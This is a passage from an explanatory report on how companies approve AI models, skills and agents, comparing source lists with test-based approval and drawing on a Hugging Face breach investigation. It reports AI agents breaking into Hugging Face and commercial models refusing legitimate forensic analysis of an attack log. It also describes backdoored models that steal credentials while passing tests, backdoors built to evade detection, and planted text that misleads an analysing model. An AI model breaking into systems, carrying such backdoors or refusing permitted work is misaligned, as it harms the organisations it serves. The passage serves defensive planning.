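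Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has promised that Hugging Face will stay open to all developers and that users will not need Nvidia's chips (DW quotes the announcement). Nothing so far shows that he will break this promise. But if approvals end when a source changes owners, many companies would have to review Hugging Face at about the same time. More than 200,000 companies use it, according to The Indian Express's *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion* (2026), and few could easily replace a hub with over three million models. Companies can reduce their dependence by saving the files they need and their hashes before the sale closes.

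A change of ownership can also lead a different supplier to withdraw. SpaceX recently bought the maker of Cursor, a popular AI coding tool. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI then announced its models would not be available in Cursor from November 2026, because it could not be sure that SpaceX would respect its contract. A company that had approved both Cursor and OpenAI could still lose access to OpenAI's models in Cursor. Its list should record which suppliers each product depends on.

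### Why Hugging Face used GLM-5.2

To investigate the July breach, Hugging Face had to analyze a log of more than 17,000 events caused by the attacking agents. It wanted to use AI agents to reconstruct what had happened, find the passwords and keys involved, and separate real damage from decoys. It first sent this work to leading commercial models over the internet. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the log contained real attack commands, and they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Fortune (2026) later identified the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable.

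Hugging Face then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, and ran it on its own machines. The company says AI analysis let it finish in hours what would usually take days. Running the model locally also kept the attacker's data, and the credentials mentioned in it, inside the company.

A list designed for everyday work could have excluded GLM-5.2. If the company had approved only American commercial models, its investigators would have had to break the rule, work much more slowly or seek emergency approval during an attack.

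Some common reasons to exclude a Chinese developer were also weak here, because Hugging Face ran its own copy of the model. The model might still have had a backdoor, and the attacker could have left text in the log to mislead it. Investigators could reduce both risks by denying the model internet access and checking its main findings against the original log.

Hugging Face recommends choosing and vetting a capable model for one's own machines before an incident, but says its experience is not an argument against safeguards on commercial models. Companies could also apply in advance for access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's most capable cyber models, which are offered to selected organisations. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs told SC Media that he still uses Claude Opus 4.6 for security work because newer models block more legitimate analysis. That works only as long as Anthropic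 keeps offering the older model.

An approved set should therefore include models that are unlikely to all become unavailable, or all refuse a task, for the same reason. Three commercial services with similar filters might all have refused to process Hugging Face's log. The company with the gpt-oss assistant could keep an open-weight model from a developer in another country on an isolated machine, approved only for emergencies. It should test that model on real attack logs before an emergency, because the SANS Internet Storm Center warns against assuming that investigation tools will accept such material.

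Someone has to test a reserve model and keep the software that runs it up to date. A model as large as GLM-5.2 would also need much better hardware than the company's small machine. Renting that hardware after an attack might be cheaper than buying it, but the company would then have to send the log to another supplier.

### Do lists favour large vendors?

Approval often requires documents, a contract and someone to answer security questions. Large vendors have staff for this, but volunteers who publish free models usually don't, so a list can favour large vendors even if nobody intends it to. The manager who writes the list may also prefer a well-known source because that choice is easier to defend if something goes wrong.

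Limiting the list to original developers could be a substantial loss, because it would also exclude the popular re-publishers who make models small enough to run on an ordinary computer.

The owner of a hub or catalogue may also have a direct interest in who gets approved. A critic in Fortune (2026) argues that owning Hugging Face would give Nvidia an incentive to favour its own products over its competitors'. Nvidia already offers more than 500 models there and could now promote them as the platform's owner. This is a prediction, but Nvidia has promised to keep the hub open. A company that only buys AI has no such interest, but its list could still serve a vendor's interest if it approves everything in that vendor's catalogue and nothing else.

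A developer's size is a poor guide to its security. LiteLLM was widely used when attackers published malicious versions, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. A company can treat small developers more fairly by reading and approving one version of their work, without promising to trust later releases. This works well for a short skill but less well for a fine-tuned model, because nobody can read the weights. Unknown developers of fine-tuned models therefore remain at a disadvantage.

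### Approving by test

A company could instead admit any artefact that passes stated tests, whoever made it. Rohit Valia, chief executive of Tumeryk, argued in SC Media that organisations need to test open models for changes in behaviour as well as flaws in code. He recommended an AI trust score, which suits his company's business. Still, tests can reveal problems that a company relying on a supplier's reputation would miss, as CAISI's tests of DeepSeek's models did.

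With *p*₁ for the chance that an artefact from anyone is malicious and *p*₂ for the chance with an approved source, tests admit about as few malicious artefacts as a source list if they catch a share *d* of them:

*d* = 1 − *p*₂ ÷ *p*₁

With the earlier illustrative values of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000, this gives

*d* = 1 − 0.00001 ÷ 0.001 = 0.99

The tests would have to catch 99% of malicious artefacts. The best skill scanner in Guo's comparison came close to that rate for malicious code but did much worse on attacks written in plain language. Khilar's method missed every backdoor designed to evade it.

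If the company publishes its tests, honest developers know what they have to achieve, but attackers can practise on the same tests. If it keeps the tests secret, a rejected developer cannot tell whether the decision was fair. A reasonable compromise is to publish the required properties, such as running no code when loaded, and keep some of the test prompts private.

A source list can keep admitting a supplier's artefacts after a thief takes over its account. A test result applies only to the version tested, so every update needs another test. The company can combine the two rules by using the source to decide which artefacts to test and admitting only the versions that pass. This takes more work than either rule alone, so whether it is worthwhile depends on what the system can do.

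### Three systems under the two rules

Testing can reasonably replace a list of approved sources for a chatbot that has no tools, runs on an isolated machine, and answers questions about public documents. The company can require a non-executable format, replace the chat template with a reviewed one, and measure accuracy and political slant. A hidden backdoor could still cause a bad answer, but it could not make the chatbot steal a password or send a file. Staff should not run commands the chatbot suggests, because Mir2k's attack depended on users doing that.

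However, if the chatbot is an online service and staff enter confidential documents, the company has to approve the provider, even though the chatbot has no tools. Testing the chatbot's answers can't show what the provider does with the data.

A coding agent with credentials needs both an approved developer and pinned versions of its plugins and packages. Models with Pallakonda's credential-stealing backdoor did well on ordinary tests, so passing them is weak evidence that an unknown model can be trusted with passwords. Approving the developer reduces the chance of this attack, and pinning protects against a malicious update. The company should also test how well the agent resists instructions in outside text, check its commands before they run, and give it short-lived credentials for one project at a time.

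An attacker may be willing to spend years on a backdoor for a single defence system, and could practise against any public test. The buyer therefore has good reason to exclude developers before testing if a hostile government could coerce them. The remaining developers can still make mistakes or lose control of an account, so each version also needs private tests by people who don't work for the supplier or negotiate its contract.

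The military would also need a second model that it had already tested, and at least one copy that no supplier could suspend. Its exclusions should allow narrow exceptions. If its approved models refused to analyse an attack, a Chinese open-weight model on an isolated machine might be the safest practical choice. Section 1532 allows waivers for cases like this, but starting the paperwork only after an attack would delay the military's response.
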